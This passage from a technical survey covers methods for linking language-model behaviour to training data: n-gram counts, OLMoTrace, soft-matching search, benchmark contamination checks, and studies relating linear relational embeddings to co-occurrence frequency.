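Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, took 36 scientific papers, legal opinions and medical case reports published after OLMo 2's data cutoff and used infini-gram to confirm that they weren't in the model's training corpus. They had language models paraphrase each document and rewrite it as blog posts, textbook chapters and question-and-answer pages. In one experiment they resumed pretraining OLMo 2 7B for 100 steps, with the same number of tokens about the documents in every condition.

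| Added text | Log-probability of the factual phrase | Factual multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | −16.30 | 34.3% |
| Original, repeated | −10.00 | 37.2% |
| Original and nine paraphrases | −10.33 | 37.5% |
| Original, paraphrases and new formats | −9.56 | 40.3% |
| New formats only | −11.99 | 42.3% |

Repeating the original raised the probability of the factual phrases more than the new formats alone did, but the new formats led to better answers even though they contained the target phrases less often. Counting those phrases would therefore have predicted the wrong order for multiple-choice accuracy. The advantage of varied text appeared only in models with at least 7 billion parameters, and most of the text was synthetic. A version with human-written text gave similar results but covered only two documents.

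*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) found a similar pattern in two Qwen3 models. After training on repeated statements of a fact, the models often gave answers that were roughly right but not exact. They were more accurate under strict marking when trained on varied examples. But variety doesn't always help. In Hubble, training on paraphrased biographies made it easier to recover personal details from a name alone, but training on paraphrased test questions didn't help the models answer the originals.

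A researcher should therefore report the number of distinct contexts as well as the number of occurrences. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) is a useful precedent because, for each passage, it separately counted exact duplicates, passages with nearly identical wording and passages with similar meaning.

For a short string, infini-gram can provide an estimate of the number of distinct contexts. Take a random sample of matches and extend each one by, say, 20 tokens on either side. Then look up m, the number of times the extended string occurs in the corpus:

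distinct contexts ≈ T × average of 1/m over the sampled matches

where T is the string's occurrence count. This is the same correction as the one for document frequency in the previous section.

In the "copper roof" example, m is 900 for each match from the copied page. If the other 100 contexts are all different, m is 1 for each of them. A sample of 200 matches would typically contain 180 from the page and 20 others, so the average of 1/m is (180/900 + 20)/200 = 0.101. The estimate is 1,000 × 0.101 = 101 distinct contexts, which is correct, although the sampling error is about 21.

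The choice of 20 tokens is arbitrary. Shortening the window can merge different sentences that share a common phrase into one context, while lengthening it can split copies of a page with different dates or adverts into several. The estimate is worth repeating with 10 and 40 tokens. If the ranking of the strings changes, the researcher will have to read some of the matching documents to find out which window counts contexts more accurately.

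## Retrieving matching documents, and what verbatim matching misses

A count combines all of a string's meanings. "Crane", like "Dante", has more than one, and its count includes both birds and building machinery. A researcher studying a component that links "crane" to other birds can estimate how many matches concern the bird by reading a random sample of them. If 30 out of 100 do, the relevant count is about 30% of the total, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

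This works only if the researcher already knows which string to look up. OLMoTrace instead starts from a model's output and finds the strings worth looking up.

### The five steps of OLMoTrace

Liu and colleagues describe the process as follows.

1. OLMoTrace splits the response into Llama-2 tokens and finds every stretch, or span, that appears verbatim in the training data. A span can't begin or end partway through a word, and it can't contain a full stop or line break except at its end. OLMoTrace drops any span that lies inside a longer one. The spans that remain are called maximal.
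2. It keeps the rarest spans. The number it keeps is 5% of the response's length in tokens, rounded up, so a response of 458 tokens gets 23.
3. For each of these spans, it fetches snippets from up to 10 training documents. If there are more matches, it picks 10 at random.
4. It merges overlapping spans into one highlight, and merges snippets that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that scores a document by the query words it contains and gives more weight to rare words. The query is the user's prompt plus the model's response.

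In the second step, OLMoTrace measures rarity by multiplying the unigram probabilities of the span's tokens:

P(span) = P(w₁) × P(w₂) × … × P(wₘ)

A span of five common tokens with a probability of 0.01 each has a combined probability of 10⁻¹⁰. A span of three unusual tokens with a probability of 0.00001 each has a combined probability of 10⁻¹⁵, so OLMoTrace would keep the shorter span first. An earlier version ranked spans by length and retrieved less relevant documents.

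This filter leaves out common text, so text without a highlight may still match the training data.

Highlighted text can be misleading too. If one document contains "was made of copper", another contains "of copper wire", and the response contains "was made of copper wire", OLMoTrace may highlight the whole phrase. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) point out that a merged span like this may never occur in the corpus. In fact it can't, because the first step would have found it as one longer span. It is therefore worth looking up a highlighted phrase in infini-gram before treating it as a quotation.

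### Finding the longest match with one lookup

The first step takes the most computing. A response of 458 tokens contains about 105,000 spans, and looking up each one would be slow, so OLMoTrace searches the suffix array only once for each starting position.

If a string isn't in the corpus, the search still ends where the string would go in alphabetical order. The corpus suffix that shares the longest prefix with the string must be next to that position, so OLMoTrace only has to compare the string with the suffixes on either side.

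We can try this with the corpus "aabaca" from earlier. Its sorted suffixes are a, aabaca, abaca, aca, baca and ca. Suppose the model's response is "bacb" and each letter is a token.

| Starting position | Rest of the response | Neighbouring suffixes | Longest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bacb | baca, ca | bac |
| 2 | acb | aca, baca | ac |
| 3 | cb | ca, end of list | c |
| 4 | b | not needed, since "b" occurs in the corpus | b |

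OLMoTrace then goes through the matches in order and keeps each one that ends later than all the earlier ones. The matches "ac" and "c" end at the same letter as "bac", so they lie inside it and OLMoTrace drops them. The final "b" ends one letter later, so OLMoTrace keeps it, which leaves "bac" and "b" as the maximal spans.

The searches for different starting positions run in parallel, so disk speed limits how fast they finish. Each search takes about 40 steps on each of 12 shards, with two disk reads per step, or about 960 reads per token. At 80,000 reads per second, a 458-token response should take about 5.5 seconds.

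### Speed and relevance

Liu and colleagues measured an average of 4.46 seconds, slightly below this estimate. They tested 98 conversations with OLMo models, in which the responses averaged 458 tokens, and searched 4.6 trillion tokens from 3.2 billion documents.

They also graded the relevance of the retrieved documents from 0 to 3. For a question about breast cancer symptoms, a snippet about heart attack symptoms would get 0, one about cancer in general would get 1, and one about a symptom of breast cancer would get 3. For an early version of the system, a human expert gave the first document an average of 1.90 and the top five an average of 1.43. GPT-4o gave the same results slightly lower averages, 1.73 and 1.28, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the expert's.

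The researchers then used GPT-4o's scores to tune the settings. The final version scored 1.82 for the first document and 1.50 for the top five. These scores may be slightly too high, because the tuning and the final grading seem to have used the same conversations. Still, 37% of the first documents scored below 2, meaning they were on a different or broader topic or contained too little information to judge.

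### Why a match is not a cause

Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the output. The warning follows because OLMoTrace never uses the model. If a person typed the same prompt and response by hand, OLMoTrace would search for exactly the same spans.

Barez and colleagues therefore describe it as a tool for retrieving text the model may have memorised. They contrast it with influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected an output by using the model's gradients (the changes to its weights that training on an example would produce). Liu and colleagues think influence functions require too much computation to use on trillions of tokens.

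*InfiniSearch* asked OLMo 2 32B about vicarious trauma, the distress that people can develop from working with trauma victims. The model listed symptoms "such as anxiety, depression, burnout". OLMoTrace found those words in documents about perfectionism and about doctors' mental health, and matched a nearby phrase to a document about nicotine and caffeine. These documents may have helped the model learn how lists of symptoms are usually worded, but it probably didn't learn about vicarious trauma from them.

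### Uses in a study of circuits

**Candidate sources.** OLMoTrace can reveal possible explanations a researcher hadn't considered. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, OLMo correctly solved a problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. OLMoTrace found one step of the solution, the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, verbatim in the post-training data. Anyone studying how the model calculates would have to consider that it might have memorized the answer. They could test this with a similar calculation that doesn't occur in the data, perhaps the 715 ways to choose 4 things from 13, and see whether the same components matter.

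Long matches like this are rare in ordinary use. Barmina and colleagues tested three fully open models, including OLMo 3 32B, with their own version of OLMoTrace. Fewer than 1% of outputs contained a match of 50 tokens or more when the prompt was an everyday sentence, compared with 9–14% when the prompt was the first 50 tokens of a training document. Only 1–2% of those latter outputs reproduced the next 50 tokens of the same document, so most of the long matches came from other documents, and a researcher who checked only the prompt's source would have missed them.

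**Contrast prompts.** Activation patching needs pairs of prompts that differ in one relevant way, and matching documents are a good source of them. In the documents about trauma, doctors and perfectionism, the same list of symptoms continues differently:

| Topic | Continuation of "such as anxiety, depression, burnout" |
|---|---|
| Vicarious trauma (the model's response) | "and changes in outlook on life" |
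| Doctors' mental health | "and exhaustion" |
| Perfectionism | "and eating disorders" |

If a component stores the list, it should promote "burnout" after "anxiety, depression" whatever the topic. If it tracks the topic, it should promote "eating disorders" mainly in the text about perfectionism, and patching its activation from that text into the text about doctors should raise the score for "eating disorders". These prompts come almost entirely from real sentences, so they avoid the problem with altered ones, in which the substituted word often fits less well.

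**Novelty checks.** Many experiments need prompts that the model has never been trained on. Barmina and colleagues had to build a 52 TB index of Dolma 3 to search it for 2,000 everyday English sentences written by volunteers. They found 826 of the sentences (41%) and had to discard them.

Even when a whole sentence is absent from the corpus, parts of it may appear there. The prompts that passed the check still contained matches of 6.5 to 8 tokens on average, and one match was 49 tokens long. A match of seven or eight tokens is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned a particular passage.

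Longer texts pass the check more easily because a single changed comma would hide a whole paragraph. *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025) looked up edited Wikipedia paragraphs from reading tests in the training data of several OLMo models and found between 1% and 9% of them, depending on the test and the model. Passing is therefore less reassuring for a long text, and it is better to search for shorter stretches as well.

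### Paraphrases, synonyms and translations

Verbatim search misses training text that expresses the same thing in different words. In *SoftMatcha*, Deguchi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) mention inflected forms such as "sing" and "sang", and informal spellings such as "how r u". Paraphrases are harder to anticipate, and translations share almost no words with the original. If a model learned a fact mostly from French pages, a search for the English sentence could return no matches.

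The training texts that shape a circuit may have unrelated meanings. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that the samples with the most influence on induction heads ranged from XML code to lists of web domains, but all contained repetition.

To handle synonyms, *InfiniSearch* uses a second language model to generate related terms, such as "compassion fatigue" and "secondary traumatic stress" for "vicarious trauma". It combines the terms into queries for infini-gram and ranks the results by similarity to the original question. On a standard retrieval test, the key terms in the questions alone could reach 70% of the relevant documents on average, and adding the related terms raised this to 85%.

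The researchers also split part of OLMo's answer about vicarious trauma into eleven claims. For each claim, they ranked OLMoTrace's documents together with their own. OLMoTrace's highest-ranked document for each claim came 84.5th on average, and none came higher than 46th. The test covers only one response, and the ranking favours documents that resemble the claim, whereas OLMoTrace looks for matching wording. Related terms can also bring up irrelevant documents, as when "cognitive disruption" brought up one about concussion.

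### Renamed variables

Programmers often rename variables when they reuse code, and language models can do the same. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) tested whether OLMoTrace could still find the source. They cut fragments of different lengths from a set of 100,000 pieces of code. In each fragment, any word longer than three letters that appeared more than twice had a 20% chance of being replaced throughout by a random string.

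They compared OLMoTrace with their own tool, HybridSourceTracker, which uses a neural network to pick 100 similar pieces of code, then ranks them by how many short character sequences they share with the fragment. The scores below are mean reciprocal ranks, so a tool would get 100% if it always listed the true source first and 50% if it always listed it second.

| Fragment length in tokens | OLMoTrace | HybridSourceTracker |
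|---|---|---|
| 7 | 26.1% | 10.5% |
| 15 | 31.4% | 35.0% |
| 30 | 39.2% | 68.9% |
| 60 | 44.3% | 89.6% |
| 120 | 53.4% | 95.4% |
| 480 | 67.3% | 99.3% |

OLMoTrace did better on the shortest fragments but worse on those of 15 tokens or more. Gurioli and colleagues explain that every renamed variable splits a matching span in two. A 7-token fragment contains about two names on average and usually stays in one piece, while a 60-token fragment contains about 16. Renaming breaks the longer fragment into short pieces that many other files share, so the true source no longer ranks first.

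This explanation is plausible, but the published results don't include OLMoTrace's scores on fragments with their original names, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from renaming. Line breaks may be another cause. OLMoTrace doesn't let a span continue past a line break, and a 60-token fragment covers six or seven lines. If the test kept that rule, OLMoTrace would have split even unchanged code into short pieces. Barmina and colleagues dropped the rule in their own version for this reason.

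A zero count for a function is poor evidence that the function is new to the model. A researcher can get better evidence by searching for the parts between the variable names, joined with AND.

### How SoftMatcha 2 finds similar wording

*SoftMatcha 2* (ICML 2026) finds close variants of a phrase as well as exact copies. It combines a suffix array with word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Words used in similar ways have similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

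In the original SoftMatcha, a passage matches if each of its words is similar enough to the corresponding word in the query. SoftMatcha 2 combines the cosines c₁ to cₘ into a single score:

similarity = 1 − log_β [1 + Σ (β^(1 − cᵢ) − 1)], with β = 10,000

For "gold medal" and "bronze medals", the cosine is 0.63 between "gold" and "bronze" and 0.85 between "medal" and "medals". The two powers of β are 10,000^0.37 ≈ 30.2 and 10,000^0.15 ≈ 4.0, so the expression in brackets is 1 + 29.2 + 3.0 = 33.2. Its logarithm to base 10,000 is 0.38, and the similarity is 0.62. This is just below the lower of the two cosines because the second mismatch slightly reduces the similarity.

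SoftMatcha 2 also matches passages that add or omit a word. It multiplies their scores by a penalty, which is mild for words that carry little information. For the query "importance of the machine learning", the phrase "importance of machine learning" scores 0.85.

The difficulty is that the number of possible variants grows exponentially with the length of the query. SoftMatcha 2 handles this by building them one word at a time. For "olympics gold medal", it works like this:

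1. List the terms similar to "olympics" and keep those that occur in the corpus.
2. Extend each of them with terms similar to "gold", and again keep only the combinations that occur.
3. Do the same with "medal".

Most combinations of words never occur in any text, so the list stays fairly short. With this and two smaller shortcuts, the number of lookups grows by a factor of 2.3 for each extra word, compared with 5.2 without them. Over five extra words, the number of lookups increases 64-fold instead of about 3,700-fold.

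In tests on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages with 1.4 trillion tokens, SoftMatcha 2's median search took 90 milliseconds, and 95% of searches took less than 280. The index keeps a small part of its sorted list in memory so that each lookup needs only one read from disk, but it takes up 21.6 TB and limits queries to 12 tokens.

FineWeb-Edu isn't the pretraining corpus of GPT-J, Pythia or OLMo, so a study of those models would need a new index. The FineWeb-Edu index took 54 hours to build on a machine with 1 TB of memory.

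### A test on benchmark questions

Developers want to know whether the questions in a benchmark also appear in the training data, because a model could then answer from memory. *SoftMatcha 2* searched FineWeb-Edu for 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks. It split each question into overlapping stretches of 10 tokens and flagged the question if at least 80% of the stretches had a match with a similarity of 0.6 or more.

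Exact matching flagged 338 questions. Soft matching flagged another 36, and the researchers read all 36 and judged 29 to be real cases. In 18 of those, the corpus contained nearly the same wording, for example with an extra comma. In the other 11, it contained the same question with different details, usually numbers. One benchmark question gives the sum of two numbers as 25 and their difference as 11, and asks for the larger number. The corpus has the same problem with 139 and 19, followed by the solution.

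This second kind matters most for research on circuits. A verbatim search would find no match for the question, and the answer is indeed new, but the model may have learned the method from an almost identical example. A circuit that solves the problem could be specific to that wording, so the researcher should test it on problems that are worded differently as well as on new numbers.

Soft matching added only about 9% to the number of contaminated questions, but paraphrases could still be common, because SoftMatcha 2 can miss them. It compares individual words, so it can't match "U.S." with "United States", and it would also miss a thorough rewording. It uses separate word vectors for each language, so it isn't designed to find translations.

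In a separate experiment on paraphrases, the researchers asked GPT-5.4 to reword 400 sentences, then searched for their sources among 10,000 documents. Searches for exact four-word stretches ranked the right document first 66% of the time, compared with 84% for SoftMatcha 2 and 83% for BM25, which ignores word order. All three would probably do much worse among billions of documents, where many more would contain similar phrases.

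### What a soft count adds and what it makes arbitrary

It is tempting to add up the matches for all the variants and use the total as a better count. The total would include spellings and word forms that nobody thought to look up, and these can far outnumber the original. But it also depends on the similarity threshold. Here are the five closest matches for "olympics gold medalist" in FineWeb-Edu, from *SoftMatcha 2*, with a running total:

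| Phrase | Similarity | Count | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| olympics gold medalist | 1.000 | 838 | 838 |
| olympics gold medallist | 0.891 | 456 | 1,294 |
| olympic gold medalist | 0.864 | 95,816 | 97,110 |
| olympics silver medalist | 0.848 | 500 | 97,610 |
| olympic gold medallist | 0.820 | 22,506 | 120,116 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.87 to 0.86 multiplies the count by 75, a change of 4.3 on a natural-log scale. That would be large enough to hide most of the effects a circuit study might measure. No threshold gives the right set of phrases, because "Olympic gold medallist" means the same as the query but scores lower than "olympics silver medalist", which describes a different achievement.

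The published experiments use thresholds of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.6 for different tasks. The researchers chose 0.45 because about 90% of their test queries then returned the full 20 variants. That is sensible for a search page but unrelated to which phrases a language model treats alike. Because of the 20-variant limit, a total across variants would also undercount phrases with many variants more than phrases with few.

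The word vectors are also a problem, because they don't come from the model under study. Words with opposite meanings often have similar vectors, since people use them in similar sentences. In Deguchi and colleagues' examples, "John was born in" matches "Edward had died in". Such matches would only add noise when testing a component that recalls birthplaces.

Using a language model's own tokens doesn't solve this. With Llama-2's tokens and vectors, SoftMatcha 2 split "chocolate" into three pieces and returned unrelated combinations of similar pieces. The scores also changed, so a threshold chosen for one set of vectors can't simply be reused with another. The capitalized "Gold medal" scored only 0.54 against "gold medal", and "silver medal" scored 0.27.

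A safer method is to find variants with soft search and then count them exactly. A researcher can run SoftMatcha 2 on any large corpus, read the list of matches, and decide which phrases the hypothesis covers. Infini-gram can then count those phrases, along with their capitalised forms, in the model's own training data. If a component supposedly detects Olympic champions, the count should include "olympic gold medallist" but not "olympics silver medalist". If it supposedly detects Olympic athletes in general, the count should include both.

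## Testing whether fact representations follow co-occurrence counts

Merullo and colleagues conducted one of the most thorough comparisons between measurements inside a model and counts from its training text. A very simple formula captures how a model gets from one name to the other for some relations, such as countries and their largest cities, but works badly for others, such as stars and their constellations. Merullo and colleagues suspected that the difference came from how often the two names appear together in the corpus.

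### A linear map from subject to object

When a model completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet", its early and middle layers first build up a vector at the last token of "Miles Davis". Call this vector s. Later layers produce another vector, o, at the end of the prompt, and the model's prediction comes from o. The computation between the two runs through many layers and isn't linear. But Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, found that for some relations a linear map with an offset gives nearly the same result:

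o ≈ βWs + b

Here W is a matrix, b is the offset and β is a number that scales W. The same W, b and β have to work for every subject in the relation, so the map that takes Miles Davis to "trumpet" should also take Cat Stevens to "guitar". This map is called a linear relational embedding (LRE).

Hernandez and colleagues get W and b from the model itself.

1. They run the model on a prompt about one subject and compute the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each number in o would change if each number in s changed slightly.
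2. They calculate the offset that makes o = Ws + b exactly true for this subject.
3. They repeat this for seven more subjects and average the results.

The averaged W tends to underestimate how much o changes from one subject to the next, so they scale it up with β.

An LRE gets two scores. Faithfulness is the share of subjects for which the LRE and the full model predict the same next token. Causality measures whether a researcher can use the LRE to change the model's answer. To get "guitar" for Miles Davis, we need a change in s that moves o to o′, the vector that produces "guitar" for Cat Stevens. With β set to 1, this is

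Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

Suppose each vector were a single number, with W = 2 and b = 1. If s is 3 for Miles Davis, then o is 7. If o′ is 11, o must rise by 4, so s must rise by 4/2 = 2. The researcher replaces the 3 with a 5 and runs the remaining layers. The edit succeeds if the model now predicts "guitar". A real W rarely has a reliable inverse, so Hernandez and colleagues use an approximate one that leaves out W's weakest directions.

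Causality is closely related to activation patching. A high score shows that the later layers respond to the information the LRE picks out, but it doesn't identify which attention heads or MLP blocks produce that response.

Hernandez and colleagues looked for LREs for 47 relations. For 48% of them, the LRE matched the model's prediction for most subjects. The LRE for companies and their chief executives did poorly, even though the test included only companies for which the model gave the right answer.

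### Comparing LREs with counts

Merullo and colleagues took 25 factual relations with 10,488 different subjects and objects from this dataset, then dropped one relation from the analysis. They tested GPT-J and two models trained on versions of Dolma, OLMo-7B and OLMo-1B. For the OLMo models, they used Batch Search counts up to each of eight checkpoints. They couldn't reconstruct GPT-J's training batches, so they used WIMBD's document counts for the whole Pile.

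They fitted each LRE on eight examples, whether or not the model answered them correctly, so they could use the same examples at every checkpoint, even early ones where the model got few facts right. Using wrongly answered examples made little difference to the scores. They then compared each relation's causality with the average number of co-occurrences per subject–object pair.

The correlation was 0.82 for co-occurrence counts, higher than for either name's count alone. Merullo and colleagues treated a causality score above 0.9 as indicating a nearly perfectly linear representation. Average causality passed 0.9 above roughly 1,000 co-occurrences per pair in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. Larger models may need fewer examples, but three models are too few to establish this, as Merullo and colleagues acknowledge.

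The thresholds held at every stage of training. At the first checkpoint, after 41 billion tokens (2% of training), relations whose pairs had passed the threshold already tended to have good LREs. This counts against the idea that LREs depend only on how long a model has trained, since then all the relations should improve at about the same time. But frequent relations may also be easier to represent. If the relation between countries and their largest cities is easy for some other reason, its LRE would form early whatever the count.

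According to the study's abstract, LREs form "consistently (but not exclusively)" above the thresholds, so a relation with a lower count can still have a good one. The study's conclusion overstates this by saying that frequencies below the threshold won't yield LREs, which contradicts the abstract. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) repeats the conclusion's claim.

OLMo-7B can get facts right without a good LRE, and the clearest case is stars and their constellations. Given five worked examples, the model named the right constellation 84% of the time, but the LRE's causality was only 44%, and the pairs co-occurred only about 21 times on average. Products and the companies that make them showed a similar gap. The gap was reversed for foods and their countries at one point during training, when causality was 65% and accuracy was 42%. In the final model, accuracy and causality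 differed by 11 percentage points on average.

### Predicting counts from an LRE

If LREs follow corpus counts, we should be able to use them to estimate how often a name occurs in a corpus nobody can search. Merullo and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to do this. They tested it on names from one relation at a time, after training it on the other relations.

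LRE scores much improved the estimates for objects (about 70% were within a factor of ten) but hardly helped for co-occurrences. The typical error for objects was a factor of 8 with LRE scores, and a factor of 67 when the forest used only the model's accuracy and log-probabilities. The most useful measurement was a strict version of causality, which counts an edit only if the intended object becomes the model's top prediction.

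They also trained the forest on one model and tested it on another, after adjusting for the amount of training text. The figures are the share of estimates within a factor of ten:

| Count to predict | Trained on | Tested on | LRE scores | Log-probabilities | Guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | OLMo | GPT-J | 65% | 42% | 31% |
| Object | GPT-J | OLMo | 49% | 41% | 41% |
| Subject and object together | OLMo | GPT-J | 76% | 66% | 57% |
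| Subject and object together | GPT-J | OLMo | 68% | 60% | 67% |

The margins of error are between 7 and 17 points, so LRE scores have a clear advantage only in the first row. Transfer from OLMo to GPT-J worked fairly well for object counts, but transfer from GPT-J to OLMo may not have worked at all.

Co-occurrence correlates best with causality but is hard to predict. One reason is that most counts lie close to their average, so guessing the average already does well. Another is that the estimates depend heavily on the subject chosen. "Princess Diana" occurs 27,094 times in the Pile, but the forest estimated 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry. Its estimate for Boötes, the constellation that contains Arcturus, was 346 times too high. These errors are too large for the estimates to be used to check the count of any single name.

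### A weaker correlation in OLMo 3

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, made a similar comparison for OLMo 3 7B. They counted documents in the model's three published training mixes, which took about 1,200 processor-core hours.

| | Merullo and colleagues | Rohweder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Relations | 24 | 28 |
| Co-occurrence | Both names in one training sequence (one document for GPT-J) | Both names in one document |
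| LRE score | Causality | Faithfulness |
| Type of correlation | Pearson | Spearman (ranks only) |
| Correlation with co-occurrence | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| Correlation with subject count | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| Correlation with object count | 0.59 | 0.57 |

Co-occurrence still correlates with LRE quality, but less strongly, and it is no longer a better predictor than the object's count alone. The gap between 0.46 and 0.57 means little with 28 relations. The drop from 0.82 is harder to interpret because the model, the relations and the score all changed.

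The switch to a different score may explain much of it. If a relation has only a few possible answers, an LRE can be faithful without using much information about the subject. The relation between landmarks and continents, which Merullo and colleagues left out for this reason, scored 0.92. The relation between people and their native languages, in which about 31 subjects share each answer, also scored 0.92. A fairer replication would measure causality in OLMo 3.

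Rohweder and colleagues' main result is that a measurement they call an entity lens predicts LRE faithfulness better than any of the counts. They gave the model a neutral prompt, such as "Miles Davis is known for", and used Jacobians from similar prompts to rank every token by how strongly the subject's representation promotes it. Then they looked up the rank of the model's answer to the real question, such as which instrument Davis played. The entity lens uses no information about the relation, yet it correlated with LRE faithfulness at 0.74. The correlation was lower in some other models, at 0.43 in GPT-J and 0.50 in Pythia 6.9B.

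Rohweder and colleagues conclude that the quality of an LRE depends mostly on how prominent the answer is in the subject's representation. Frequency could still matter. If "Miles Davis" and "trumpet" often appear together, training may make "trumpet" prominent in the representation of Miles Davis, and that prominence may be why the LRE works. One could test this by checking whether co-occurrence still predicts LRE quality among relations with similar entity-lens scores. If it did, frequency would have to affect LRE quality partly through something other than prominence.

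The same study suggests another reason why the star relation has a poor LRE. For the star "rho01 Cnc", the entity lens ranked "machining" and "manufacturing" near the top, apparently because CNC also stands for computerised machine control. This ambiguity could hurt the LRE independently of the name's low count. The name could also help explain the high accuracy, since "Cnc" is the standard abbreviation for Cancer. The model may be able to work out the answer from the name once the prompt makes clear that the question is about constellations.

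Rohweder and colleagues also provide a little evidence from within a single relation. They tested LREs for capitals on 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city. The model gave all 22 capitals correctly. The LRE got 7 of 9 right for countries in the original dataset, but only 5 of the 13 they had added, which they describe as rarer in text. For Ivory Coast and Morocco it gave Paris. The frequency explanation predicts this pattern, but a difference this large in that direction would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

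### How much two dozen relations can show

With 24 independent data points, a correlation of 0.82 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.62 to 0.92. This is good evidence of a positive relationship, but weaker evidence that co-occurrence matters more than the subject's count, because the correlation for the subject's count, 0.66, lies inside that interval. Adding checkpoints does not add independent data points, because they come from the same 24 relations.

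The relations aren't independent, either. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) applied the linear map for each relation to the subjects of every other relation. Many maps worked on relations they weren't fitted to, with some scores above 0.7. The maps seemed to extract broad properties, such as which country something belongs to. Rohweder and colleagues also replaced the subject-dependent part of the LRE for capitals with the one for largest cities, and the modified LRE still named 12 of the 22 capitals, as many as before. Several country relations in the data may therefore be closer to one observation than to several.

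With so few relations, one or two errors can change the result. OLMo 3's tokeniser treats the space before a year as a separate token. Rohweder and colleagues' LREs for presidents' birth and election years at first got perfect faithfulness scores because both the LREs and the model were predicting that space. If these two scores had not been corrected, the entity lens's correlation would have been 0.42 instead of 0.74.

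Scoring only the first token causes a similar problem with names. For 54 of 91 people, the model's answer to where they studied began with "University", so an LRE that predicts "University" counts as correct without identifying which university. Hernandez and colleagues' original scores have the same limitation.

Each relation's count is also an average, which a few very common pairs can dominate. Suppose a relation has 50 pairs, one of which co-occurs 50,000 times while the rest co-occur 20 times each. The average is about 1,020, just above OLMo-7B's threshold, although 49 of the 50 pairs are rare. The threshold therefore doesn't show that a model needs 1,000 examples of a fact to represent it linearly. In Rohweder and colleagues' data, averaging the logarithms of the counts, which reduces the influence of common pairs, changed the correlation only from 0.46 to 0.42. Uneven counts probably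 don't explain the overall trend, but they make the exact thresholds hard to interpret.

In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four models questions about invented subjects, such as which constellation contains a star called Bolo-03459. The models were more likely to make up an answer, rather than decline to give one, when a linear map fitted the relation well (correlations of 0.58 to 0.84). The invented names should almost never co-occur with any answer, so a good map for a relation is poor evidence that the model has learned a particular pair. Lu and colleagues didn't measure how often each relation appears in training data, which they list as a possible confounder.

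Low scores are also ambiguous because, as Merullo and colleagues point out, linear representations of common concepts may be easier to find with current methods. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) call the Jacobian approximation crude. They instead trained a linear map to reproduce the model's output probabilities, and found linear structure that LREs had missed. Their relations included the tense of a sentence and whether a statement is true, and they made no corpus counts, so their result doesn't show that rare facts have undetected linear representations. Training such maps on Merullo and colleagues' relations would help to show whether they do.

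For eight commonsense relations, such as fruits and their colours, the correlation with co-occurrence was only 0.42. Eight relations are too few to distinguish this from either zero or 0.82. Co-occurrence is also a worse measure of exposure for these relations, because a corpus can contain many explanations of what historians do without containing the words "researching history", one of the subjects in the data.

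Merullo and colleagues say they can't draw causal conclusions without retraining models on altered data. An earlier workshop version, *The Mutual Relationship between Corpus Frequency and Linear Representations in Language Models*, went further, saying that LREs appear to form "as a result of consistent repeated occurrences". The later paper drops this wording but still suggests adjusting training data to reach the thresholds, which would work only if frequency is a cause. The prediction test doesn't help establish causation, because a correlation can support predictions in both directions whatever produced it.

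### Counting entities instead of names

Two other studies compared co-occurrence counts with whether a model recalls a fact. Neither measured LREs, but they help show how much the choice of count matters.

In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained 12 models of up to 1 billion parameters on Wikipedia. They first labelled the people, places and organisations in the text, including indirect mentions. A search for "Buffalo Bills" misses passages that call the football team "the Bills" or "the team", while a search for "Buffalo" also finds the city and the animal. When they searched for the full name, as few as 84% of the passages found were about the right entity. Adding all known aliases and ignoring capitalisation cut this share to 27%. With their labels, it stayed above 97%.

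With these better counts, the number of passages that mentioned both subject and answer still predicted accuracy better than the count for either one alone. This supports the order that Merullo and colleagues found, with pairs ahead of single names. But accuracy didn't depend on frequency alone. Between checkpoints, the largest model forgot some facts that had appeared more than 1,000 times in training and learned others that had appeared ten times or fewer. Among the most frequent facts, those it recalled correctly had more often appeared with both names written out in full. String counts may therefore measure useful exposure better than their poor coverage suggests, at least for common facts.

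Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tested OLMo-7B on 1,197 facts in 12 languages and used WIMBD to count the Dolma documents that contained both names in each fact. The correlation between the logarithm of this count and the probability of recall was 0.93. It was already 0.95 after about 125 billion tokens of training, so the pattern appeared early in this study too.

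Counts predict individual facts less well than this correlation suggests. A single fact is either recalled or not, so the probability of recall has to be calculated over groups of facts, and grouping removes much of the variation. For English, the best cut-off, 108 documents, correctly classified 82% of facts as recalled or not. The model recalled about 80% of English facts, so predicting success every time would have been nearly as accurate. The model also recalled some rare facts in other languages, mostly when their English versions were common, so a count in one language can miss relevant training text in another.

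### Which components recall the facts

An LRE treats all the layers between subject and answer as a single step. Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, examined what happens within those layers. They tested 40 snapshots of OLMo-7B, taken between 20 billion and 838 billion training tokens, and the final model on 160 facts from ten relations.

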